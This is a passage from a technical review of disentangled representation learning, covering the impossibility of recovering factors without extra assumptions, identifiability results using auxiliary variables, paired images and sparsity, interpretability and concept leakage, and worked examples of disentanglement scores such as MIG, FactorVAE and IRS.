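Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Sums and differences of independent normal variables are jointly normal, so zero covariance makes u₁ and u₂ independent. They therefore have the same joint distribution as s₁ and s₂. If one decoder draws the right image from size and brightness, a second can draw it from u₁ and u₂ by first rotating them back. The two models fit the data equally well, but in the second, increasing size by 1 raises both latents by 0.71.

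With a nonlinear decoder, independent factors can be mixed into new independent variables even if they don't follow bell curves. The sum and difference of two evenly spread factors are dependent, so a penalty on total correlation would detect that simpler kind of mixing. Linear ICA relies on the same fact when it requires sources that don't follow bell curves. But suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can replace each value with the point on the bell curve that has the same share of the distribution below it, rotate the two results by 45 degrees, and convert each back to a value between 0 and 1. The pair (0.9, 0.6) becomes (1.28, 0.25) on the bell curves, then (0.73, 1.09) after the rotation, and finally (0.77, 0.86). Lowering only the first factor to 0.5 gives (0.43, 0.57), so both new variables change. Yet the new variables are also independent and evenly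 spread. Total correlation is therefore zero for both codes, and FactorVAE's penalty doesn't favor either one.

The general proof follows the same steps, using each factor's own distribution for the conversion and any rotation that mixes all the variables. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had already shown that nonlinear ICA, in which the mixture can be any invertible function instead of a matrix, has infinitely many solutions without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction in which every new variable depends on every old one. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proved that the solution is still not unique if the prior allows dependent latents, as long as the prior is the same for every image.

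The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images have structure that a network might exploit. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) accept, in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that some models may naturally settle on the true factors instead of a mixture. For this to happen, the model must have an inductive bias that favours a particular solution, and that solution must match the way the data arose. A bias can therefore work on one dataset and fail on another, and even on a single dataset it may be too weak to give the same result from every random starting point.

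### The preference built into a VAE

One of these biases has a fairly complete explanation. The VAE's objective favours some rotations of the latents over others, even though its prior is the same in every direction. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this preference to a simplification in the encoder, which makes the noise independent across latents and therefore always aligned with the latent axes.

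Their example is a linear decoder that turns two latents, x and y, into three pixel values:

4x + y,  −3x + y,  5x − y

Noise with variances σₓ² and σᵧ² adds an expected squared error of

(16 + 9 + 25) σₓ² + (1 + 1 + 1) σᵧ² = 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²

For a given Kullback–Leibler penalty, the product σₓσᵧ is roughly fixed. The smallest possible error from noise is then 2√(50 × 3), or 24.5, times that product, and the encoder reaches it by giving x much less noise than y. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the reconstructions from the means just as good, but the error from noise becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², with a minimum of 52.4 times the product. Both latents now affect the error about equally, so the encoder can no longer keep it low by putting most of the noise in an unimportant one.

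In general, the minimum depends on the lengths of the decoder's columns. Each column lists how much each pixel changes per unit of one latent. Two columns form the sides of a parallelogram. Rotating the latents doesn't change its area, and for a given area, the product of the side lengths is smallest when the sides are perpendicular. Training therefore favours latents that change the image in perpendicular directions. These are the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which orders perpendicular directions by how much the data varies along them. For a curved decoder, the argument applies locally around each image. It also assumes that every latent is either precise or pure noise, which Rolínek and colleagues found to be nearly true for more than 90 percent of training.

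To test the explanation, they let the encoder produce noise that was correlated between latents. A β-VAE's average disentanglement score on dSprites then fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to a plain autoencoder's 0.09.

Perpendicular directions are not always the true factors. In the example, the columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1) are not quite perpendicular, and a further rotation of about 5 degrees would lower the minimum from 24.5 to 23.2. If x and y were the true factors, a VAE would do better by mixing them slightly, and would mix them more if their effects on the image overlapped more. A different problem arises when two factors have equally strong, perpendicular effects, as the horizontal and vertical positions of a round blob do. Every rotation is then equally good, so this mechanism does not favor the two coordinates over the two diagonals.

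### Auxiliary variables

A guarantee that the factors can be recovered requires the model to be identifiable, which means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the factors except for changes that don't mix them, such as reordering or rescaling. Research on nonlinear ICA achieved identifiability by adding a second observation, u, to each data point. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) allow u to be a time index, the history of a time series or any other available information. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and u from pairs in which u is random.

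Khemakhem and colleagues brought this approach to VAEs. Their iVAE replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on u, and assumes that the factors are independent once u is known. Suppose u marks two segments of a video. In the first, size has variance 1 and brightness has variance 4, and in the second these are reversed. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ from the earlier example would have a correlation of −0.6 in the first segment and +0.6 in the second. An ordinary VAE could still use the rotated code because these correlations cancel over the whole video, but the iVAE can't because its latents must be independent within each segment.

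The theorem also requires that different factor values never give the same noise-free observation, and that the factors' distributions belong to a broad standard family whose parameters change enough with u. If the means and variances of n bell curves both change, u needs at least 2n + 1 values, or 11 for five factors. The model then recovers every factor, though possibly in a different order and with each rescaled separately, possibly nonlinearly. But if only the means change, the rotated variables remain independent in every segment, so the factors may still be mixed.

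Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on simulated time series with five sources, 40 segments and 1,000 samples per segment, mixed by a neural network. Under the best one-to-one matching, the average correlation between the true sources and the iVAE's latents was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the sources. The published paper also claimed a guarantee for discrete observations, but a later correction withdrew it because of an error in the proof.

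### Pairs of images

It is often easier to tell that two images share a property than to assign that property a value. For example, two photographs may show the same glasses, even though there is no scale for styles of glasses. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what such comparisons can guarantee. They split disentanglement into two requirements. A latent is *consistent* with size if the size of the drawn object never changes while that latent is fixed. It is *restricted* to size if changing only that latent changes nothing but size.

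A latent can be consistent with a factor without being restricted to it. For example, a code's first latent might be size and its second hue minus size, wrapped around the colour wheel. Fixing the first latent fixes the size, so it is consistent with size. But changing it while the second stays fixed also changes the hue, so it isn't restricted to size. If hue is evenly spread around the wheel and independent of size, the two latents are also independent of each other, so a penalty on total correlation would be zero.

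Shu and colleagues proved that three kinds of extra information guarantee consistency for a factor, but not restrictiveness: labels for the factor, pairs of images known to share it, and comparisons of which image has more of it. Pairs in which only that factor differs guarantee restrictiveness but not consistency. These guarantees hold provided that the model matches the distribution of the data together with the extra information. Having either kind of pair for every factor is enough to make each latent match one known factor, up to an invertible change of scale, because consistency for all factors implies restrictiveness for all of them, and vice versa. Unlike most results in this area, this one doesn't assume that the factors are independent.

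To test the theory, Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, each with supervision aimed at one of the two requirements for a single factor. The two were strongly correlated across the models, although neither implies the other. The supervision can't explain the correlation, so they attribute it to the models' inductive bias. This supports the reply to the impossibility theorem, but it also means that earlier researchers could easily have mistaken a bias that happened to help for a guarantee.

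*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) assumes much less knowledge about the pairs. The second image keeps some factors of the first and draws new values for the rest, but nobody records which factors changed. If a pair differs only in size, one true factor changes but both rotated variables change, so a model that has to explain the pair with one changed latent can't use the rotated code. The theorem requires independent, continuous factors, a smooth and invertible decoder, and a known, fixed number of changed factors. It guarantees that the factors can be recovered, except for their order and a separate change of scale for each one.

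The theorem also requires that, for every factor, there can be two pairs whose sets of shared factors overlap only in that factor. If there are five factors and only one changes within each pair, each pair shares four factors, so any two of these sets have at least three factors in common. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover some of the most natural cases, such as consecutive video frames in which only one thing moves.

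For practical use, Locatello and colleagues designed Ada-GVAE, which doesn't require the number of changed factors as an input. It encodes both images and measures, for each latent, the divergence between the two encoder distributions. It treats a latent as changed if its divergence is above a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergences. With divergences of 0.1, 0.2, 4.0 and 0.1, the threshold is 2.05, so only the third latent counts as changed. For the remaining latents, the method averages the two distributions, which forces the pair to share a single value for each, and then reconstructs both images.

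They trained 6,000 models with paired images on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D and compared them with 9,000 models trained without pairs. The adaptive methods clearly scored higher. They remained competitive even when the researchers used factor labels to pick the best unpaired models but only reconstruction error to pick the adaptive ones. Most of the adaptive methods worked best with β = 1, without the heavier penalty of β-VAE. On MPI3D, Ada-GVAE did better when fewer factors changed between paired images, including in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

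Annotations of which factor changed helped further when no other factor had changed. But methods that rely on these annotations got worse when other factors had changed too, which is likely in real recordings. Ada-GVAE avoids this weakness, but the evidence for it is limited because the experimenters made every pair by resampling known factors, so the assumption that some factors stay the same was nearly always true.

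### Sparse mechanisms and restricted decoders

Pairs work because few factors change at once. A related assumption is that each factor affects only a few things. Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues used this assumption, called mechanism sparsity, to prove identifiability in 2022, and *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extended it to the parameters of physical systems. Suppose one parameter affects only the first of two measured variables and another affects only the second, so the system has two causal links. If a model instead stores half the sum and half the difference of the parameters, it needs both numbers to predict either variable, which makes four links. A model limited to two links has to keep the parameters separate.

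The true system must also be sparse in such a way that no parameter affects every variable that another parameter affects. Three balls that all collide with one another don't meet this condition, because over time the elasticity of each affects the motion of all three. But a collision between balls A and B involves only their two elasticities, and a collision between A and C involves only those of A and C, so the elasticity of A is the only one that matters in both.

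Baumgartner and colleagues therefore let the links depend on the state of the system. They prove that the parameters can be recovered, up to their order and a smooth, invertible change of scale for each, if the effects vary enough and the learned model has no more links than the true one. They couldn't enforce the limit on links directly, so they penalised links instead. The method recovered the parameters in four simulated domains where the baselines failed.

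Another option is to restrict the decoder, as linear ICA does. Conformal decoders, which preserve angles, are also identifiable up to a limited set of changes. At any point, all factors must then change the data by the same amount and in mutually perpendicular directions. This condition is very restrictive. Cunningham (2026) notes in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* that when there are as many latents as data dimensions, and more than two, the only conformal maps are Möbius transformations, which combine shifts, rotations, rescalings and inversions.

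*Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reviews structural sparsity, an assumption that allows a wider range of nonlinear decoders. For each factor, some set of observed variables must have only that factor in common. The factors are then identifiable up to their order and a separate change of scale for each. The assumption fails on dSprites because every pixel that the shape can reach depends on both x and y position, so no set of pixels has only size or only rotation in common.

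Li and colleagues combine this assumption with auxiliary variables, so that each can partly make up for the other. With auxiliary variables alone, recovering n factors typically requires 2n + 1 values of the auxiliary variable, or 21 values for ten factors. If the sparse structure narrows the problem to groups of at most three factors, seven values are enough. The guarantee still requires smooth distributions and factors that are independent once the auxiliary variable is known.

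### Dropping the global model

Most of these theorems assume an invertible map between all factors and all data. Cunningham's Riemannian ICA (RICA) needs one only near a chosen data point. It uses the probability density of the data and a metric, which is a rule for measuring distances between nearby data points. The metric can come from a trained encoder. If the variables in some coordinate system are independent, the log density is a sum with one term per variable, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. RICA searches for perpendicular directions at the chosen point that make these mixed derivatives zero, after correcting for the curvature that the metric creates.

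The directions are unique up to sign and order if the remaining second derivatives, one per direction, all differ. For the two bell curves with variance 1, both second derivatives are −1 in every rotation, so they cannot determine which rotation is correct. RICA's notion of disentanglement is also weaker than the usual one, because it tests independence only at one point and only through second derivatives.

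Simulations tested RICA with about 32 sources on four kinds of space, including a sphere and a flat torus, each in two coordinate systems. After matching, RICA's latents had an average correlation of 1.00 with the true sources, compared with 0.38 to 0.99 for a standard linear ICA algorithm, depending on the space and coordinates. But the simulations followed RICA's own model, and RICA was given the exact density and metric. It failed when samples lay too far from the chosen point. Cunningham thinks the method needs too much computation for typical pretrained encoders, so it remains unknown whether it would find recognisable factors in one.

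*Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams, 2026) questions a different assumption, local isometry, which some identifiability results use. It requires equal steps in different factors to change the data by equal amounts, after a fixed choice of units. For a coloured shape on a black background, a change of hue affects every pixel of the shape, while a change of scale affects only its edge. The effect of hue on the image therefore grows in proportion to the scale s, and the effect of scale grows in proportion to √s. When the shape becomes four times as wide, the ratio of the two effects doubles, so no fixed choice of units can keep them equal.

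Their alternative, FactoMap, represents data with a grid of prototype images and trains neighbouring prototypes to look alike. For hue and scale, the grid is a cone with hue running around it and scale along it, so the circle of hues widens as the shape grows. Normalised mutual information (from 0 to 1) between hue and the best-matching latent was 0.89 for FactoMap and 0.67 for a β-VAE, whose hue latent covered only part of the colour wheel. The β-VAE did better on scale, with 0.87 against 0.78. FactoMap handles only two factors so far, and the user must supply the shape of the grid. It replaces the assumption of uniform geometry with prior knowledge about the factors, and there is no proof that it makes the factors identifiable.

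### Checking the assumptions

Researchers can't tell from a good fit to the data whether a model has found the true factors, because the rotated model fits equally well. They have to check the assumptions in some other way, and how thoroughly they can do this varies.

Some of the assumptions are easy to refute. Most of the guarantees require every factor to be determined by the image, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no method can recover its full angle from a picture. In photographs, one object may hide another. The theorem on unannotated pairs also assumes continuous factors, but shape in dSprites has only three values. Because the standard test images violate these assumptions, success on them is evidence about the methods more than confirmation of the proofs.

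Paired data allows a more direct test. As Shu and colleagues point out, a researcher who has pairs of images that share a factor can encode both images and check whether the corresponding latent stays the same, without knowing the factor's value. With pairs that differ only in that factor, the researcher can check whether the other latents stay the same. Both tests depend on the pairs sharing the factors they are supposed to share. This is realistic if an experimenter controls the scene and changes one factor at a time, but much less so for frames from an ordinary video, where the light may change while an object moves.

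With auxiliary variables, a researcher can count the values of u and check whether the learned latents are independent within each one, but can't check whether the true factors are, because nobody has observed them. In hospital scans grouped by clinic, for example, age and disease severity could easily be related within every clinic, and a model that assumes they are independent would have to represent them in some other way. Sparsity is similarly hard to check, because the number of links in the true system is usually part of what the researcher wants to find out.

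## Why a separated factor may still be hard to understand

Even if every assumption holds and a network recovers the true factors, the latents are unlabeled. Each one depends on a single factor, but someone still has to work out what it stands for. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) builds a theory of interpretability around this task.

### Attaching names to latents

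In their model, a network and a person observe the same image. The network turns it into latents, and the person turns it into their own named concepts. These concepts need not be the generative factors. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that few people could describe, whereas its redness is obvious to almost everyone but causes nothing in the apple. Concepts also differ between people. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that would mean nothing to the patient, so a code can be interpretable to the doctor but not to the patient.

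Marconato and colleagues call the task "name transfer". It is as if the person had a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the latents. If they can tell which latent responds when they turn the size knob, and how it responds, they can call that latent "size". In practice, researchers feed the network images with known concept values and look for matches between concepts and latents.

A representation is aligned with the person's concepts if this works for every latent that is meant to be interpretable. In the simplest case, where some of the generative factors are themselves concepts that the person has, each such latent mⱼ must have the form

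mⱼ = μⱼ(gᵢ, nⱼ)

where gᵢ is one factor, nⱼ is independent noise and μⱼ is some function. There are two conditions:

- **D1:** while gᵢ stays fixed, mⱼ doesn't change, even if someone forcibly changes the other factors.
- **D2:** as gᵢ increases, the average of mⱼ over the noise always rises or always falls.

The word "forcibly" allows for correlated factors. In photographs of animals, a latent for body size will correlate with leg thickness, but it still meets D1 if changing only leg thickness would not change the latent.

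Marconato and colleagues proved that disentanglement is equivalent to D1 alone. They define a representation as disentangled if every latent has some factor that insulates it from the other factors. Size, for example, insulates a latent if, once size is fixed, the latent's distribution is the same whether the other factors vary as usual or are set to any chosen values.

D1 implies disentanglement because if a latent depends only on size and noise, setting the other factors can't affect it. For the converse, suppose that a latent depends on both size and horizontal position. If size is fixed, moving the shape still changes the latent, and if position is fixed, resizing the shape still changes it. Fixing any single factor therefore leaves the latent sensitive to at least one other, so the representation isn't disentangled. Neither half of the proof uses D2.

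### A latent that scrambles size

Number the six sizes in dSprites from 1 (smallest) to 6, and suppose that a latent encodes them like this:

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

This latent meets D1, because moving, turning or replacing the shape doesn't change it. It has 2.58 bits of mutual information with size, which is the maximum, and none with any other factor. But someone who raises it from 1 to 6 sees shapes of size 2, 4, 6, 1, 5 and 3. After the first three pictures they would expect another large shape, but the fourth is the smallest. The correlation between size and the latent is only 0.09. Only two of the 720 ways to assign the values 1 to 6 to the six sizes meet D2.

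Some definitions of interpretability would accept this latent. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, treat interpretability as a separate property that informative, independent latents may lack. But they call a latent z fully interpretable with respect to a concept y if

I(z; y) = H(z) = H(y)

This only requires that z and y determine each other. For the scrambled latent all three quantities are 2.58 bits, so it passes.

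How often training would produce such a latent is a separate question. A heavy penalty in a VAE pushes similar images next to each other in latent space, which discourages scrambling. A continuous one-to-one function on an interval must either always rise or always fall, so a theorem that guarantees a smooth, invertible change of scale for a continuous factor also guarantees D2. Scrambling is mainly a risk for discrete factors and discontinuous encoders. A latent can also satisfy D2 and still be hard to use, for example if it barely changes between sizes 1 and 5 and then jumps at 6.

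In other cases D2 is too strict. Square, ellipse and heart have no natural order, so "always rises" has no meaning for shape. Marconato and colleagues therefore propose a second version for blocks of latents. A block may mix the concepts within it, as polar coordinates mix horizontal and vertical position, but not concepts from different blocks. This version replaces D2 with the requirement that a person can work out in their head how the concepts turn into the latents. This requirement fits the cases better but is left undefined, since what people can work out depends on their knowledge and abilities. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest user studies.

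People may misunderstand even a fully aligned code because they are inattentive or overloaded with information. They can also misunderstand it because name transfer goes in only one direction, from the person's concepts to the latents. For example, people expect a piece of metal to change colour when heated. A network could have aligned latents for temperature and colour but no link between them, so turning up the temperature latent would leave the metal grey.

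### When a latent contains more than its name

The opposite problem is a latent whose name only partly fits. Concept leakage occurs when a latent meant for one concept also carries information about another. Suppose a latent named "red" also responds to a few blue objects, and a classifier accepts one of those objects because of that response. The explanation "accepted because it is red" then describes the computation correctly but is wrong about the object.

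Leakage has mostly come up in concept-based models, which predict named concepts and then classify using only those. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gave an early demonstration, which Marconato, Passerini and Teso repeated in *GlanceNets* (2022). They trained two latents to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using only images of those digits. A simple classifier then used the two latents to sort the other eight digits into odd and even. It was right about 64 percent of the time, when it should have done no better than chance.

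In a second experiment, the GlanceNets paper trained latents for shape, size and rotation on dSprites images, with labels for those three factors. Position had no latent and hardly varied, because the shapes stayed near the centre. The paper then moved the shapes and tested whether the latents revealed how far each one was from a reference point. A classifier was right about 90 percent of the time with an ordinary concept-based model and 99 percent with a VAE-based one. GlanceNets, the paper's own method, adds a check that rejects unfamiliar images. This removed nearly all the leakage because the model doesn't use the latents for rejected images, but the check doesn't remove the position information from the latents themselves.

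Marconato and colleagues later proved that aligned latents can't leak. This is compatible with the 99 percent figure, because a model that has only seen centred shapes may be aligned for those and not for others. They also argue that zero leakage implies clean latents, but they apply an inequality in the wrong direction. Zero leakage on one task is weak evidence about other tasks, because a latent named "size" could encode vertical position and still show no leakage on a task that depends only on horizontal position.

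Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the more information leaks, the more it hides a model's reasoning from the people overseeing it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that correcting a leaky concept by hand may also lower the model's accuracy, because the edit replaces the leaked information with the concept alone.

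Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that such claims are often unfalsifiable because their proponents don't define interpretability. He compared two models that identify bird species from 22 named concepts, too few to tell all 200 species apart. The first could use only the concepts and reached 47.6 percent accuracy. The second also had 500 unnamed activations and reached 73.3 percent, while predicting the concepts almost equally well. For a typical species, about four of the second model's five most heavily weighted inputs matched the first model's. Without a training penalty for errors the model makes when given the correct concepts, only two of the five matched.

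This defence covers a milder case than the "red" latent. The extra information is mostly outside the named concepts, so their names stay accurate. But the explanation still leaves out whatever accounts for nearly 26 points of accuracy. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes extra information about the task, which can be useful if it is well controlled, from information about one concept inside another, which is always undesirable. D1 forbids this second kind.

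### Factors without human names

Name transfer also works only if the person has a concept to transfer. Whitney explains that this seems a safe assumption in vision and hearing because people are very good at inferring what produced a scene or a sound, and they already think in separate causes. In other domains, people may have no word for the true factors, as with the blended latent in his share-price example. He also imagines videos in which each pixel changes hue in proportion to the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled code would represent this rule exactly, but a table of English object names and colour changes would be easier to understand.

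Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, conclude that training has to include some bias towards human concepts. Their reason is that rotated latents can be just as informative and independent as the originals, as in Locatello and colleagues' proof. In Shapes3D, for example, one latent may control wall colour and another floor colour. After a rotation, each latent changes both colours, and people notice the mixing immediately. Labels would show which latents match human concepts, but Zhu and colleagues wanted to avoid labels, so they relied on two general traits of these concepts. A concept usually affects a consistent area of the image, as a fringe affects the top of a face, and it usually produces a visually simple change.

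They tested the second trait by rotating the two colour latents and adding up the visual differences between neighbouring pictures, as measured by an image-recognition network. The total was lowest where each latent controlled one colour. A score based on this idea also agreed fairly well with DCI, a measure of whether each latent predicts only one factor. Across 1,800 models trained on dSprites, the rank correlation was 0.44, rising to 0.72 when they left out models with four or fewer active latents. This shows that the bias favours separated factors on artificial images, but not that people understand the resulting codes better. Such a bias also gives no basis for choosing between equally simple vocabularies. Zhu and colleagues note that colour can be described as red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness, and an unsupervised model has no information about which one its user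 wants.

### Whether separation is at least necessary

A defender of disentanglement can accept all of this and still argue that people need one factor per latent for short and stable descriptions. The scrambled latent even supports this argument. To predict an arbitrary one-to-one code for dSprites, a person may need a table with a row for each of the 737,280 images. If each latent depends on one factor, five tables with 3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32 = 113 rows in total are enough, even if every latent is badly scrambled. D2 can then replace a table with a rule such as "higher means larger", but only because D1 has already split the problem into one table per factor.

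Marconato and colleagues make a similar calculation for name transfer. With ten independent yes-or-no concepts, a person can match names to aligned latents in about ten trials, one per concept. If the latents are an arbitrary invertible mixture of the concepts, matching may take up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) trials.

A description of a mixed latent may hold only while the factors it combines keep their usual relationship. A latent that averages body size and leg thickness would appear to measure body size in most animals, but its value would be too low for a moose, which has thin legs for its size. If the latent depended on size alone, the label "body size" would still be accurate for the moose.

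Both calculations assume the worst kind of mixture, though. The sum-and-difference code is entangled, but anyone can recover x and y from it with simple arithmetic. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues concede that rotating an intuitive coordinate system gives another intuitive one. They later added that approximate alignment is enough, since people communicate well without agreeing exactly on what words mean, and that only the concepts used in an explanation need to be aligned. A defender can answer that x and y form a single block, position, and that nobody could read a latent that mixed nose shape with sky colour. This is plausible, but the blocks have to be chosen before the test, because the claim can't be tested if any readable mixture can be declared a block afterwards.

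Experiments could count against either view. To test whether D1 is sufficient, researchers could give people two codes that both meet it, one with sizes in order and one with sizes scrambled, and ask them to predict what each latent will do. If people did equally well on both after the same amount of practice, the main argument for D2 would fail. If they learned to predict nameless factors as quickly as familiar ones, the lack of a name would matter much less than Whitney supposes. To test whether separation is necessary, researchers could mix two unrelated concepts, such as size and hue, and compare the result with a separated code. The necessity claim would be doubtful if people learned the mixed code just as fast and their predictions stayed accurate when size and hue became correlated in a new way.

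## How disentanglement is measured

Experiments with people take time, so researchers usually judge a representation by a score that a computer can calculate. They can also look at latent traversals, but Kim and Mnih consider this too slow and subjective for comparing methods. A fair comparison would need traversals from many images, random starting points and stages of training. The standard scores compare the latents with generative factors the experimenters already know. A high score is therefore evidence that a network has recovered those factors, but at best indirect evidence that the network is interpretable.

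Some disentanglement scores reward codes in which each latent represents only one factor, which is the informal definition of disentanglement. Others reward codes in which only one latent represents each factor. A code that stores an angle as a cosine and a sine meets the first criterion but not the second, because it uses two latents for one factor. A code that packs size and position into a single number meets only the second, because that latent represents two factors. A few scores also measure how easily a program can work out the factors from the code.

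These properties go by several names. Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams, who proposed the DCI scores in 2018, call them disentanglement (one factor per latent), completeness (one latent per factor) and informativeness. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, independently arrived at nearly the same three, which they call modularity, compactness and explicitness. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, sort the scores into those that hold factors fixed, those that measure information, and those that train a program to predict the factors.

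### Scores from interventions

Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score together with β-VAE. The experimenter picks a factor, say size, and draws two batches of images that all have the same size but vary in everything else. The network encodes the images, and the experimenter pairs them across the two batches and averages the absolute difference in each latent over the pairs. A latent that depends only on size has an average difference of zero. A linear classifier is trained to predict the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. Locatello and colleagues use 64 pairs for each average, 10,000 averages for training and 5,000 for testing.

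The metric was meant to reward one factor per latent, but its classifier can combine evidence from all the latents, so a code that mixes factors may still score well. The classifier can also identify a factor by elimination. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that ignored rotation and still scored 100 percent on four factors, because when the latents for position and size all varied, the fixed factor had to be rotation.

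They designed the FactorVAE score to close this loophole. It works as follows:

1. Encode a large sample of images, record the variance of each latent, and discard latents that hardly vary.
2. Fix one factor at a random value and draw a batch of images in which everything else varies.
3. Divide each latent's variance in the batch by its variance in the large sample, and note which latent has the lowest result.
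4. Repeat this many times, and count how often each latent comes lowest for each fixed factor.
5. For new batches, guess the factor that most often goes with the lowest latent. The score is the share of correct guesses.

With the five factors of dSprites, random guessing would give 0.2, compared with FactorVAE's average of about 0.82.

A latent that comes lowest for two different factors reduces the score, because the guess for that latent is always the same factor. Two latents that both follow size do no harm, since both lead to the guess "size". The score therefore rewards one factor per latent, but only roughly. Suppose that size and position are independent with variance 1, and that a code stores them as

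0.8 × size + 0.6 × position  and  0.8 × position − 0.6 × size

Fixing size leaves a variance of 0.36 in the first latent and 0.64 in the second, so the first latent has the lower variance. Fixing position instead leaves 0.64 in the first and 0.36 in the second, so the second has the lower variance. With large batches, nearly every guess about which factor was fixed is therefore right, even though both latents mix size and position.

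The interventional robustness score (IRS), from Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, measures such mixing directly. To test a latent against size, the experimenter fixes the size and records the latent's average value. Next, the experimenter sets the other factors to every available combination and records the largest shift away from that average. The score compares these shifts, averaged over all sizes, with the largest shift from the latent's overall mean when nothing is fixed:

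IRS = 1 − (average largest shift with size fixed) / (largest shift with nothing fixed)

If a latent can move up to 2 units from its mean, but at most 0.5 while size stays fixed, its interventional robustness score (IRS) for size is 0.75. The latent's final score is its highest IRS for any factor. A latent therefore scores well when it encodes a single factor, and a duplicate latent scores as well as the original.

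Suter and colleagues use the largest shift to catch rare events and small effects that add up across several factors. Their definition also allows for factors that are related in the data. For example, if a 3D printer can make some shapes only in certain colours, comparing all red objects with all blue ones partly compares shapes. IRS is based on how a latent changes when someone changes the colour but not the shape, and Suter and colleagues give a way to estimate this from ordinary labelled data.

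### Scores from mutual information

Scores in this group start from a table of the mutual information between each factor and each latent. Take a test set with four equally likely positions and two equally likely sizes, so that position has an entropy of 2 bits and size 1 bit. A code with three latents might give this table, in bits:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
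| Size | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Latent 2 mostly follows size. Latents 1 and 3 both follow position.

The mutual information gap (MIG) comes from Chen and colleagues, who also developed β-TCVAE. For each factor v, it takes the latent with the most information, z₍₁₎, and the runner-up, z₍₂₎:

gap(v) = [ I(v; z₍₁₎) − I(v; z₍₂₎) ] / H(v)

MIG is the average gap over all factors. In the example, the gap is (1.8 − 1.6) / 2 = 0.1 for position and (0.8 − 0.1) / 1 = 0.7 for size, so MIG is 0.40.

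Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest latent's mutual information with the factor to penalise duplicate latents and rotated codes in which several latents each hold part of a factor. MIG thus rewards encoding each factor in a single latent, but it does not directly test whether that latent encodes other factors too. If one latent gave a different number to each of the eight combinations of position and size, and the other latents were empty, MIG would be at its maximum of 1.

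Do and Tran propose a variant, JEMMIG, that detects this. For each factor it is

H(v, z₍₁₎) − I(v; z₍₁₎) + I(v; z₍₂₎)

where H(v, z₍₁₎) is the joint entropy of the factor and its best latent. Lower is better, and a latent that matches the factor exactly gets 0 if no other latent has information about that factor. The latent with eight values has 3 bits of entropy, so it gets 3 − 2 = 1 for position and 3 − 1 = 2 for size.

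Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score reads the table by columns instead of rows. For each latent z, it compares the information about the main factor v* with the information about all the others:

modularity(z) = 1 − Σ I(v; z)² / [ (K − 1) I(v*; z)² ]

The sum runs over every factor except v*, and K is the number of factors. Latent 1 gets 1 − 0.1² / 1.8², or 0.997. Latent 2 gets 1 − 0.2² / 0.8², or 0.94, and latent 3 gets 1. The average is about 0.98.

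MIG and modularity differ so much because of latent 3. Without it, latent 2 would have the second-most information about position, at 0.2 bits, so the gap would rise to 0.8 and MIG would be 0.75. Modularity would fall slightly, to 0.97, because the average would no longer include latent 3's perfect score.

InfoMEC, from Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, reports the two properties separately. It first divides each entry by the entropy of its factor, which gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 for position and 0.1, 0.8 and 0 for size. For each latent it then takes the largest entry as a share of the column's total. InfoM, for modularity, is the average share, rescaled so that an even spread over K factors gives 0:

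InfoM = (average share − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

InfoC measures compactness. It applies the same calculation to rows, with the number of latents in place of K. In the example, the shares for the three latents are 0.9, 0.89 and 1, so InfoM is 0.86. The shares for position and size are 0.5 and 0.89, so InfoC is 0.54.

| Score | Rewards | All three latents | Without latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | one latent per factor | 0.40 | 0.75 |
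| InfoC | one latent per factor | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Modularity | one factor per latent | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| InfoM | one factor per latent | 0.86 | 0.79 |

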